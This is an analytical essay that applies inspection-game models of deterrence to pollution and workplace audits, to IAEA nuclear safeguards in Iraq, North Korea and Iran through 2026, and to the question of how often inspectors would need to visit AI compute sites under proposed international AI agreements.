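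*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reports a similar result from Dutch nursing homes. Inspectors visited the homes first without warning and later by appointment. The unannounced visits gave them better insight into the quality of care, but did not reveal more risks or different ones. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organized, perhaps because managers and documents were available. The order of the visits should have favored the unannounced ones, since a home could correct problems between the two. But Klerks and colleagues describe their study as exploratory.

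Other evidence is scarce. Klerks and colleagues found only three relevant articles in their review. Ehlers and colleagues cite an Australian pilot study in which short notice seemed likely to make more organizations fail than in earlier inspections. A later review, *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods Literature review*, concluded that the evidence was too limited to say which method worked better. A systematic review described in SUPPORT Summaries (2016) found only two suitable studies even on whether outside inspection improves health care at all.

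The theory can account for both the air pollution and the health care results. Notice helps an inspected party only if it has something to lose and can remove the evidence in time. A county near the pollution limit faces expensive restrictions on its industry, and the air can become measurably cleaner within a day. A Danish hospital in the trial faced no consequences, and two days would hardly be enough to retrain its staff. Accredited hospitals in many countries get 6 to 12 months' notice, which gives them more time to prepare, but some of the resulting improvement may be real.

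### Higher fines in the laboratory

Penalties are difficult to study in the field because legislatures rarely change them at random. In the laboratory, researchers can vary penalties and watch how both sides respond. According to the penalty paradox, when the inspector cannot commit to a visit probability, a heavier penalty should reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) notes that this effect could explain why many field studies did not find less crime where punishment was heavier, and introduces an experiment to test the prediction.

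Laboratory experiments support only half of the paradox. Heavier punishment tends to make inspectors check less, as predicted, but it also tends to reduce violations. A likely reason is that people respond to their own stakes as well as their opponent's, and few consider at first that a higher fine may lead the inspector to check less.

In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) applies the same reasoning to the inspector's incentives. Paying inspectors more for catching violators should reduce violations without increasing inspections.

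This affects how to interpret *Encouraging Compliance*, in which Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines for people caught breaking a rule in an inspection with bonuses for people found complying. They report that fines deterred violations. They note that standard theory predicts this result in their game, even though it seems to contradict the paradox, and that the theory also predicts *more* violations when there are bonuses.

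Such predictions make sense if the inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyze a game of this kind, in which a higher fine lowers the violation rate because it makes inspecting more profitable. In the single-period example with a visit cost of 0.02, a loss of *a* = 0.5 from a detected violation and visits that never miss, the inspected party violates with probability

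0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04.

If the inspector also collects a fine worth 0.5, the violation probability falls to 0.02/(1 − 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.02. If the inspector instead pays a bonus of 0.02 whenever it finds compliance, a visit to a complying party costs it twice as much, and the violation probability rises to 0.077.

In the experiment, the inspector was an employer and the inspected party was a worker who chose between high and low effort. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the results by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make workers try harder. Joint earnings were 19 percent higher with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from fines, but workers earned less than they did without them.

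In a repeated game, Nosenzo and colleagues let employers decide after each round whether to reward or punish the worker. Rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could use them whether or not they had inspected. In the second case, an employer could respond to the results it saw without paying for an inspection. International inspectors can rarely do this, since a secret violation may have no visible results until it is too late.

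### From companies to governments

The finding about predictable dates is the one most likely to apply to states. The counties Zou studied are governments too, and their officials adjusted to a public calendar even though they controlled few of the polluting factories directly. A national government has much more control over its own military bases or laboratories, and can stop an activity there on a given day with a single order. It may also have more to gain, because a secret weapons program would matter far more to a state than avoiding restrictions on industry and roads did to local officials.

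The Californian result is harder to apply. Many employers probably want a safe workplace and benefit from advice on how to achieve one, so a visit can help even if they do not fear the next one. The same may be true of a plant operator who keeps poor nuclear accounts. It is not true of a government that breaks a treaty on purpose, because that government already knows about its violation. The 9 percent drop in injuries therefore does not show how much a random visit would reduce deliberate violations by states.

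The experiment in Gujarat supports using information to direct visits, as the IAEA does under integrated safeguards. But pollution was common in Gujarat, so the regulator's inspectors could learn from previous visits which plants were likely to be the worst polluters. The IAEA has only a handful of confirmed violations to learn from. It also has a duty to treat states alike, so it has less freedom to concentrate visits on those it suspects.

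Companies and states differ most in how they are penalized. A polluting factory usually faces a fine set by law, and it cannot veto the court's decision. A state's penalty depends on what other governments, some of which may be its allies, decide after the violation is discovered. In the laboratory, everyone knows the fine before the game begins, and the experimenter always collects it. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a penalty they are sure to receive if caught, but a state may reasonably doubt that it would be punished.

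## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: detection without a certain penalty

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, and the agency's board later found each in breach of its obligations. Iraq built its weapons program where inspectors had almost no chance of detecting it. Inspectors caught North Korea early, but other governments then bargained over the consequences. For Iran, the detection probability, the penalty and the value of complying have changed several times since 2006, mostly for political reasons.

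### Iraq: visits to the wrong sites

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites. After the Gulf War that year, they learned that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons program. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, part of it was close to the sites they had been inspecting. Member states had implicitly asked the IAEA only to make sure that nobody misused known facilities and material, not to search for unknown ones.

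A state that wants a bomb can choose where to violate the treaty. In the next table, an undetected violation is worth 1 to the state, a detected one is worth −4, and the chance that anyone discovers a secret site is 0.05.

| Visits to the declared plant | Detection probability there | Value of violating there | Value of violating at the secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Some | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
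| Many | 0.9 | −3.5 | 0.75 |

Visits to the declared plant do not change the last column. But they force the violator to use a secret plant, which is more expensive because it needs its own equipment, staff and uranium. If secrecy halves the violator's gain, a detection probability of 0.1 at the secret site is enough to deter a violation, rather than 0.2. The Office of Technology Assessment considers finding undeclared facilities probably more important than small improvements at declared ones, but warns that diversion from declared sites would become more attractive if inspections there deteriorated.

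The IAEA already had the legal authority to request a special inspection of any site where it had reason to believe nuclear work was going on, but it needed the state's permission. It also had to know where to look. The agency is not an intelligence service, so it depends heavily on what other governments choose to tell it. The Additional Protocol later gave inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

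### North Korea: a discrepancy and a deal

In 1992, the IAEA took samples at North Korean nuclear facilities that American officials almost certainly could not have visited. Its investigation showed that the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

In early 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it said it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it was due to take effect. In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

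The IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors. It can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which can make binding demands and ultimately authorize military force. But the Council acts only if enough of its members agree, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

Bargaining after detection can turn the penalty into a reward. If the state expects a settlement worth *k*, a violation is worth

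(1 − *P*)*d* + *Pk*,

which is positive at every detection probability. If *k* is larger than *d*, more inspections even make violating more attractive. This does not mean that the deal was a mistake. Once the violation had happened, the United States had to choose between a freeze and a confrontation that could have led to war. North Korea also never received the finished reactors, so the deal was worth less to it than it had seemed in 1994. But a government that expects others to bargain has less reason to fear detection in the first place.

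More often, punishment is possible but uncertain. Let *B* be the loss if other governments agree to punish a detected violation, and *r* the probability that they agree. If detection alone ends the gain, deterrence requires

*P* ≥ *d*/(*rB* + *d*).

A state that already has its plutonium may keep the gain unless others act. The requirement is then

*P* ≥ *d*/[*r*(*B* + *d*)].

The table shows both for a penalty nine times the gain.

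| Chance of punishment after detection | Detection needed if detection ends the gain | Detection needed if the state keeps the gain unless punished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1/8 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1/16 | 0.64 | out of reach |

A 1/8 chance of punishment is not especially pessimistic, since it follows from three decisions in a row with even odds each. In the IAEA's case, the board has to find a violation and then report it, and the Security Council has to act.

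### Threats that are expensive to carry out

Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) studied the same trade-off between detection and punishment in a different setting in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*. In their model, the United States decides how many shipping containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation, and terrorists then decide whether to smuggle in a nuclear bomb. Using public data, they find that the United States probably has to inspect every container unless retaliation would be very damaging to the attacker. In theory, partial inspection can deter smuggling without such a threat, but it may not in practice.

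*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) restates the model and its estimates. An attack does $3 trillion of damage, which the terrorists count as their gain. Retaliation costs them $2.98 trillion after a successful attack and either nothing or $50 billion after a failed one. If acquiring and smuggling one bomb costs them $1 billion, the formula gives the following shares of containers to inspect.

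| Retaliation | Inspections never miss | Inspections miss one bomb in five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | out of reach |
| Only after a successful attack | 95% | out of reach |
| After a successful attack ($2.98 trillion) and a failed one ($50 billion) | 27% | 34% |

The $50 billion penalty for failure makes such a difference because retaliation after a successful attack has already cut the terrorists' gain to $20 billion, so the penalty is two and a half times the gain. Haphuriwat and colleagues conclude that the American position on retaliation matters as much as the percentage of containers inspected, and maybe more.

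Their model assumes that the United States carries out its threats. Shan and Zhuang instead let it decide after an attack whether to retaliate. It does so only if the cost of retaliating is lower than the loss of reputation from backing down plus the public's reward for keeping its word. If it would not retaliate after a successful attack, it has to inspect every container under their baseline estimates.

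A state is in some ways easier to punish than a terrorist group, because it has territory, trade and a government to lose, and it cannot hide. But it may also have an army and powerful allies, which make punishing it riskier. After North Korea refused the special inspection, carrying out a threat risked war on the Korean peninsula, while much of the harm from not carrying it out lay in the future.

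### Iran: fewer inspections, more findings

The board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council then ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and, when it did not, passed a series of sanctions, which the 2015 nuclear deal suspended. Russia, China and the other permanent members did not use their vetoes, so detection did lead to a penalty at that time.

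Under the deal, Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016, which gave inspectors short-notice access beyond its declared facilities. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, though inspectors could still visit declared plants. If the change lowered the chance of detecting secret work from, say, 0.3 to 0.1, the penalty ratio needed for deterrence rose from 2.3 to 9. Because Iran had accepted the protocol only provisionally, it could lower the detection probability by withdrawing consent, whereas in the models the inspector chooses that probability.

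Meanwhile, the agency was investigating uranium traces at several places that Iran had never declared. That investigation began in 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The board found Iran non-compliant seven years later. The main events since then appear in news reports and in the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

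| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| June 13–24, 2025 | Israel attacks nuclear sites, and the United States attacks three on June 22 |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| July 2, 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree on inspection procedures in Cairo |
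| November 20, 2025 | The board demands information and access, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| February 28, 2026 | A second war begins, and the IAEA has to stop its remaining fieldwork |
| June 2026 | Inspectors return to one site, the Bushehr power plant |
| September 9, 2026 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council |

The IAEA's board took 15 months to report its finding of Iranian non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but it put this off at three meetings, according to ABP Live. In the final vote, 23 countries were in favor, eight abstained and three were against, including Russia and China. A binding Council decision needs nine votes and no veto, and Russia and China can both veto, so a penalty is unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in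 Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The contrast with 2006 is the clearest evidence in the three cases that *b* is not a fixed property of a violation. The board reported Iran to the Council for similar failures both times, but the likely consequences were completely different because relations between the permanent members had changed. The status of the old sanctions is also disputed. Arms Control Association reports that they came back into force in 2025, but Iran considers this illegal and says, in a statement published by Mehr News, that some permanent members agree.

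### Air strikes as a penalty

Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's finding. The strikes differ from the penalty *b* in the models because no treaty prescribed them and the Security Council did not authorize them. The Arms Control Association calls them illegal. They also ended most inspections, which made anything Iran has done since less likely to be detected.

They affect deterrence in another way if a government concludes that it would be attacked even if it complied. Let an attack cost a state *L*. It expects an attack with probability *r* if inspectors detect a violation, and with probability *s* if they do not, whether or not it complies. The loss *sL* then occurs anyway, and the penalty that counts is only the difference,

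*b* = (*r* − *s*)*L*.

With *L* ten times the gain from a violation and *r* = 0.8, the detection probability needed for deterrence depends heavily on *s*.

| Chance of attack without a detected violation | Effective penalty ratio | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 |

Punishment deters only if compliance protects a state from it. Some Iranian politicians argue that it does not. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, a parliamentary spokesman complains that the treaty brought Iran no benefit and did not protect it from attack. Others can reply that Iran was not complying. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report, notes that the finding of non-compliance came before the war and concerned the unexplained uranium traces. But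 deterrence depends on what governments believe about *r* and *s*, including governments watching from elsewhere.

### What inspectors can see in late 2026

Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. If enriched further, it would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. The agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. By November 2026, it had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months, although it aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month.

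The IAEA has also never inspected an enrichment plant near Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location, so the declaration does little to help inspectors.

Inspectors have been able to work only at Bushehr, in June and again in September 2026. The reactor there uses Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Inspectors learn as little about Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium from these visits as they learned about Iraq's secret sites from visiting its declared ones. Satellites help a little. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign in October that Iran was repairing its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat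 reported. He has also told the Security Council that remote monitoring cannot replace access, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk.

The agency has concluded that it cannot rule out diversion, which is different from having found any. Iran blames the attacks. In the statement published by Mehr News, it argues that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime, and its ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Grossi answers that the agreement cannot lapse because of a war and that the agency already works near the front line in Ukraine. A deputy foreign minister has since tied access to a permanent end of the war and to Iran's other conditions, so withholding access looks more like a bargaining position than a response to a safety problem.

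Iran could also have an honest reason to refuse inspections. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that Tehran sees them as a way to find out how much damage the bombing did. A state that expects another attack would want to hide the damage even if it had diverted no nuclear material. Outsiders therefore cannot infer guilt from refusal alone, and a guilty state can use the same excuse.

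### Leaving as a third choice

In the models, the inspected party can only comply or violate, but a state can also leave the treaty. The NPT lets a member withdraw with only three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Let *x* be the loss a state suffers from leaving, compared with complying, after counting whatever it gains from being free to build weapons. Compliance is then its best choice only if

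*P* ≥ *d*/(*b* + *d*) and *x* ≥ 0.

Visits affect only the first condition. A state that leaves the treaty does so openly, which means inspectors have nothing to detect. Only the reaction of other governments can make leaving unattractive.

Leaving also limits the penalty for cheating. A violator who is about to be caught can let the inspectors in and lose *b*, or leave and lose *x*. It will choose the smaller loss, so the threshold becomes

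*P* ≥ *d*/[min(*b*, *x*) + *d*].

Refusing access works in the same way if it carries a smaller penalty than being found out. In the next table, the penalty for a proven violation is always nine times the gain.

| Cheapest way out for a violator | Its cost, as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, it has to take the penalty | 9 | 0.10 |
| Refusing access | 3 | 0.25 |
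| Leaving the treaty | 1 | 0.50 |
| Leaving the treaty at no cost | 0 | 1.00 |

Governments that want inspections to deter violations should therefore agree in advance on what happens to a state that shuts out inspectors or leaves the treaty. A heavier penalty for proven violations does not change the results in the last three rows.

The penalty for leaving the treaty also depends on when a state leaves. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that a state can stockpile bomb material openly in a civil program and then withdraw. If a state has no such material, three months' notice gives other governments time to respond. A state with a store of plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts in about a week. Inspectors can report the size of the stock while other governments still have time to object to it, though they cannot prevent a withdrawal.

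A state can weaken enforcement just by threatening to leave the treaty, because governments that punish it may lose what access they still have. In March 2026, Iranian lawmakers proposed a bill to leave the NPT, and they submitted another after the board reported Iran to the Security Council. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran, quotes the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council as saying that Iran still does not want nuclear weapons but might leave in response to threats. Iran had not left by mid-November, when a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

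### States are not single players

An inspection game has one inspected party with one set of payoffs. The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026) explains that a bill to leave the NPT would have to pass Iran's parliament and then the Guardian Council, which reviews the parliament's laws. In September 2026, Iran's president told an American broadcaster that the country was willing to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, while members of parliament wanted to end verification altogether. The president and these members do not have the same *b* and *d*. If a government as a whole has a penalty ratio of 9, a detection probability of 0.1 deters it. If a military faction with a ratio of 1 can start a secret program by itself, the inspector needs a detection probability of 0.5 to deter it.

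The payoffs also change over time. A government that has just lost a war may value a bomb far more than before. If *d* triples and *b* stays the same, a ratio of 9 falls to 3 and the required detection probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. An inspector who set the visit rate in calmer years would have to raise it just when the state is least willing to accept more visits.

The inspector is also less free than the models assume. It needs visas, permission for special inspections and physical safety for its staff, and its legal powers are in dispute. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, describe renewed challenges to the agency's right to check whether declarations are complete, to its use of special inspections and to its authority to investigate signs of weapons work. They want the agency and its members to rebut baseless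 challenges. Special inspections, like the challenge inspections that nobody requests, probably deter little if the agency hardly ever uses them.

### The states that never tried

A defender of inspection games can answer that the models did not fail in these cases, because the deterrence condition was not met. Inspectors were unlikely to find Iraq's secret sites, and North Korea had good reason to doubt that anyone would punish it. The condition is useful for identifying what was missing in each case, because the remedies differ. More visits to declared plants would not have helped in Iraq, nor would better chemical analysis in North Korea.

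Judging inspections by famous failures is also a problem because a state that gave up the idea of a weapons program for fear of detection leaves no record of having been deterred. Most states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have never been suspected of a violation, but most probably never wanted a bomb either, so they do not all count as successes. If 20 states would have tried without inspections and only these three did, inspections deterred 85 percent of them, but the visible record would be the same if only four would have tried and inspections deterred 25 percent.

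The defense has a weakness, because anyone can find a missing condition after the fact. It would be more convincing if states changed their behavior when the conditions changed. Iran's history is some evidence that they do. Iran accepted wider inspections in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and cut them back after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, so that compliance no longer brought the promised relief. But governments, alliances and regional conflicts also changed during those years, so other explanations also fit.

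Prediction is harder still. To calculate the necessary visit rate for Iran, an analyst in 2006 would have needed to estimate *b*, and could reasonably have based that estimate on the sanctions that followed. Twenty years later, the same estimate would have required forecasting how Russia and China would vote.

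## How often to visit an AI compute site

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit how companies and governments train AI models. Training fits a model to huge amounts of data using large numbers of chips, often over weeks or months. The chips are expensive and come from a few manufacturers, so the drafts focus on the places that house them. Inspectors would visit these AI compute sites much as they visit nuclear plants.

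### What the proposals say about visits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras.

Inspectors need to establish where the chips are and what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, because it requires access but no new technology. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one use the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data.

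*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty that covers both tasks. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025) has to be at a declared site. Countries have to update their lists of these chips at least every 90 days.

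The draft requires continuous verification at every declared site, so it sets no rate for routine visits. A technical body chooses the methods, which can include resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and devices on the chips. The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country per year at suspected undeclared sites, and the host must grant access within 24 hours.

These challenge inspections have a serious weakness. A council that initially consists of the United States and China must approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

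Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, study the narrower problem of how the United States can check that exported chips stay where they should. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with official records. Visits could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the owner's past compliance. Avellar and Grunewald don't say how often inspectors should visit either, but they consider visits too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

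Some newer work does calculate detection probabilities, but for audits of records rather than visits to compute sites. *ReplayAudit* (2026) concerns customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). An auditor checks 10 of 200 sealed records by repeating the computation. If one record is false, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter the fraud, but if ten are false, 1.45 times is enough. These figures follow from the usual deterrence condition, which assumes that someone can collect the penalty.

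*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an inspection game to data-protection audits. An auditor who examines 8 of 20 controls, and recognizes a faulty one 80 percent of the time, has a 0.32 probability of finding a given fault in one audit. Over three audits the probability rises to 0.69, but only if the fault lasts through all of them. How long a violation stays visible matters even more for AI training.

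### A rate for random visits

Suppose that an inspector visits a site at random moments, on average *λ* times a year, and that past visits have no influence on future ones. A violation has a detectable period of *T* years, and each visit during that time misses it with probability *β*. The number of visits that find the violation then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λT*(1 − *β*). The probability that no visit finds it is exp(−*λT*(1 − *β*)), which makes the detection probability

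*P* = 1 − exp(−*λT*(1 − *β*)).

Solving for the visit rate gives

*λ* = −ln(1 − *P*) / [*T*(1 − *β*)].

The next table uses *β* = 0.3. Its columns correspond to penalty ratios of 4, 1 and 1/9.

| Detectable period | Visits a year for *P* = 0.2 | Visits a year for *P* = 0.5 | Visits a year for *P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 8.3 | 26 | 86 |
| One month | 3.8 | 12 | 39 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 4.0 | 13 |
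| One year | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Both *β* and the penalty ratios are assumptions, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The most demanding case in the table requires about 270 times as many visits as the least demanding, so any single recommended rate would depend almost entirely on its author's assumptions.

As with independent monthly draws in the test-ban model, an operator gains nothing by watching for the inspector, but the number of visits varies from year to year.

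The visit rate, the detectable period and the reliability of each visit affect *P* only through their product. But reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits the gain from improving it. Reducing *β* from 0.3 to zero cuts the visits needed for the same *P* by 30 percent, while making the evidence last four times as long cuts them by 75 percent.

The formula also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation, which isn't true if the operator has a trick that works every time. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly helped smuggle servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

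An inspector who only reads stickers will miss good replicas, however many visits are made. If there is a 30 percent chance that the operator has such replicas, *P* cannot exceed 0.7. It is better to test whether the machines work, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. If 5 percent of the servers are dummies, testing 45 at random finds at least one with probability 0.9.

### What determines the detectable period

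A violation is detectable for at least as long as it lasts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that the most capable systems take months to train and that only a few companies can train them, each once or twice a year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. For runs of this size, the three-month row of the table is a reasonable starting point.

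But an agreement may also forbid much smaller runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. This makes it impractical to break the ban with a cluster small enough to go undeclared. At the same efficiency, however, a declared site with 10,000 H100s would reach the banned level in 28 hours, so an operator could start and finish the run over a weekend.

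*T* is then 28 hours if the run leaves no trace. The inspector needs 100 visits a year for a detection probability of 0.2 and more than 1,000 for 0.9. If the agreement instead banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a run on the same chips would take almost four months to exceed the limit, and the inspector would need only one visit a year for a detection probability of 0.2 and about ten for 0.9. Lowering the training limit by a factor of 100 therefore raises the necessary visit rate by the same factor.

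Progress in AI research has a similar effect. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. An agreement meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to lower its limit on computation at the same pace. A site that needed one visit in the first year would need three in the second and nine in the third. This is one reason their draft agreement also restricts research into more efficient training.

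The detectable period also depends on how much warning the operator gets. An operator with 24 hours' notice can stop a training run within minutes and spend the rest of the day deleting files. Under the draft's rules for challenge inspections, officials can watch the site during those 24 hours and search people and vehicles that leave it. That makes it harder to remove chips but doesn't stop the operator from deleting files, so *β* is close to 1 unless a record survives.

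Advance notice does much less harm when inspectors are checking where the chips are, since nobody can easily move thousands of them in a day. Avellar and Grunewald propose a check that relies on giving notice. The authorities would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An owner whose chips are abroad would struggle to meet the deadline.

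If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing, 22 such requests would include at least one missing chip with probability 0.9. The burden seems tolerable. In a study of 1,056 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and 22 requests in a year would add about half as many again. But the returned chips would show only that the owner still has them, not what they have computed.

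### Records in place of visits

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect training runs long after they end. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory while the chip is working. The developer would have to keep a full record of each run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could then repeat parts of the declared run and check that they produce the saved copies. A copy that fits no declared run would be evidence of a violation.

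In Shavit's design, inspectors who examine enough chips can detect a forbidden run from the past few months. The next table gives the number of visits a year needed to detect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with probability 0.9, if records last for 90 days after the run ends and *β* is again 0.3.

| H100 chips used | Length of the run | Visits without records | Visits with 90 days of records |
|---|---|---|---|
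| 16 | 2 years | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 117 days | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 103 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1,030 | 13 |

Records cut the number of visits needed by about 99 percent for the fastest run, but hardly at all for a slow run on a few chips. Without records, a site with 10,000 chips needs ten times as many visits as one with 1,000, but with records the two need almost the same number.

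Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips at a site took part in a forbidden run, a sample of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If one chip in a hundred took part, the sample has to be about 230 for the same chance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes a similar calculation for records of fine-tuning. If a cheat has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random has about a 65 percent chance of revealing the fraud.

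Lasting records can also make random dates unnecessary. If records reliably survive for three months, an inspector who comes on the last day of every quarter has one chance to find each violation, whenever it happened. Four visits a year on published dates then detect a violation with probability 0.7, while random visits would have to average nearly seven a year to match that. The draft treaty already requires a new list of chips every 90 days, so inspectors could read the records on the same schedule.

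All this depends on the operator being unable to alter the records. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the security features that Shavit's plan needs and may be impossible to upgrade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that secure hardware for monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, an operator may be able to forge its records.

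Even records that only reveal tampering would help a great deal. An agreement could treat a gap in the records as a violation itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for other refusals to cooperate. An operator who erased the traces of a forbidden run would then still face a penalty, though it might be smaller because the operator could blame a hardware fault. To judge that excuse, inspectors would need to know how often compliant sites lose records.

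A more basic limit is that records help inspectors prove a violation but not stop it. For the 12-day run on 1,000 chips, with 90 days of records and 1.3 visits a year, the chance of detection is 22 percent, but the chance that an inspector finds the violation before the run ends is only about 3 percent. When inspectors detect a violation, the model usually already exists, and Shavit warns that its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

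Like a state that already has its plutonium, the violator then keeps its gain unless others act. Records can therefore replace visits if the penalty outweighs the benefit of owning the model. If the aim is to prevent the model from existing at all, the critical time ends when the training run does, and evidence helps only if it reaches the inspector before then.

### Many sites and one violation

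A violator needs only one of the many sites that an inspectorate has to protect. As in Kilgour's model of two sites, the inspectorate should make a violation equally unattractive at every site. If all the sites are equally useful to a violator, they need the same detection probability, and the total number of visits grows in proportion to the number of sites.

Suppose there are 100 sites, evidence lasts three months and *β* is 0.3. The inspector needs 128 visits a year to have a 0.2 probability of detecting a violation at any given site. If it instead visits each of 20 famous sites four times a year and divides the other 48 visits among the remaining 80 sites, the probability is 0.50 at the famous sites and 0.10 at the rest. A violator with a penalty ratio of 4 would then train its model at one of the less famous sites, even though the total number of visits is the same.

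Each visit takes several people several days. The next table is based on the assumptions that a team of three spends two days at a site and two days traveling, or 12 inspector-days per visit, and that a full-time inspector has 200 such days a year.

| Detectable period | Detection probability | Visits a year to 100 sites | Inspector-days | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.2 | 128 | 1,530 | 8 |
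| Three months | 0.9 | 1,316 | 15,800 | 79 |
| Two weeks | 0.2 | 831 | 9,970 | 50 |
| Two weeks | 0.9 | 8,576 | 102,900 | 515 |

An inspectorate aiming for a detection probability of 0.9 at 100 AI compute sites would need slightly more inspector-days than the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023, even if evidence lasted three months.

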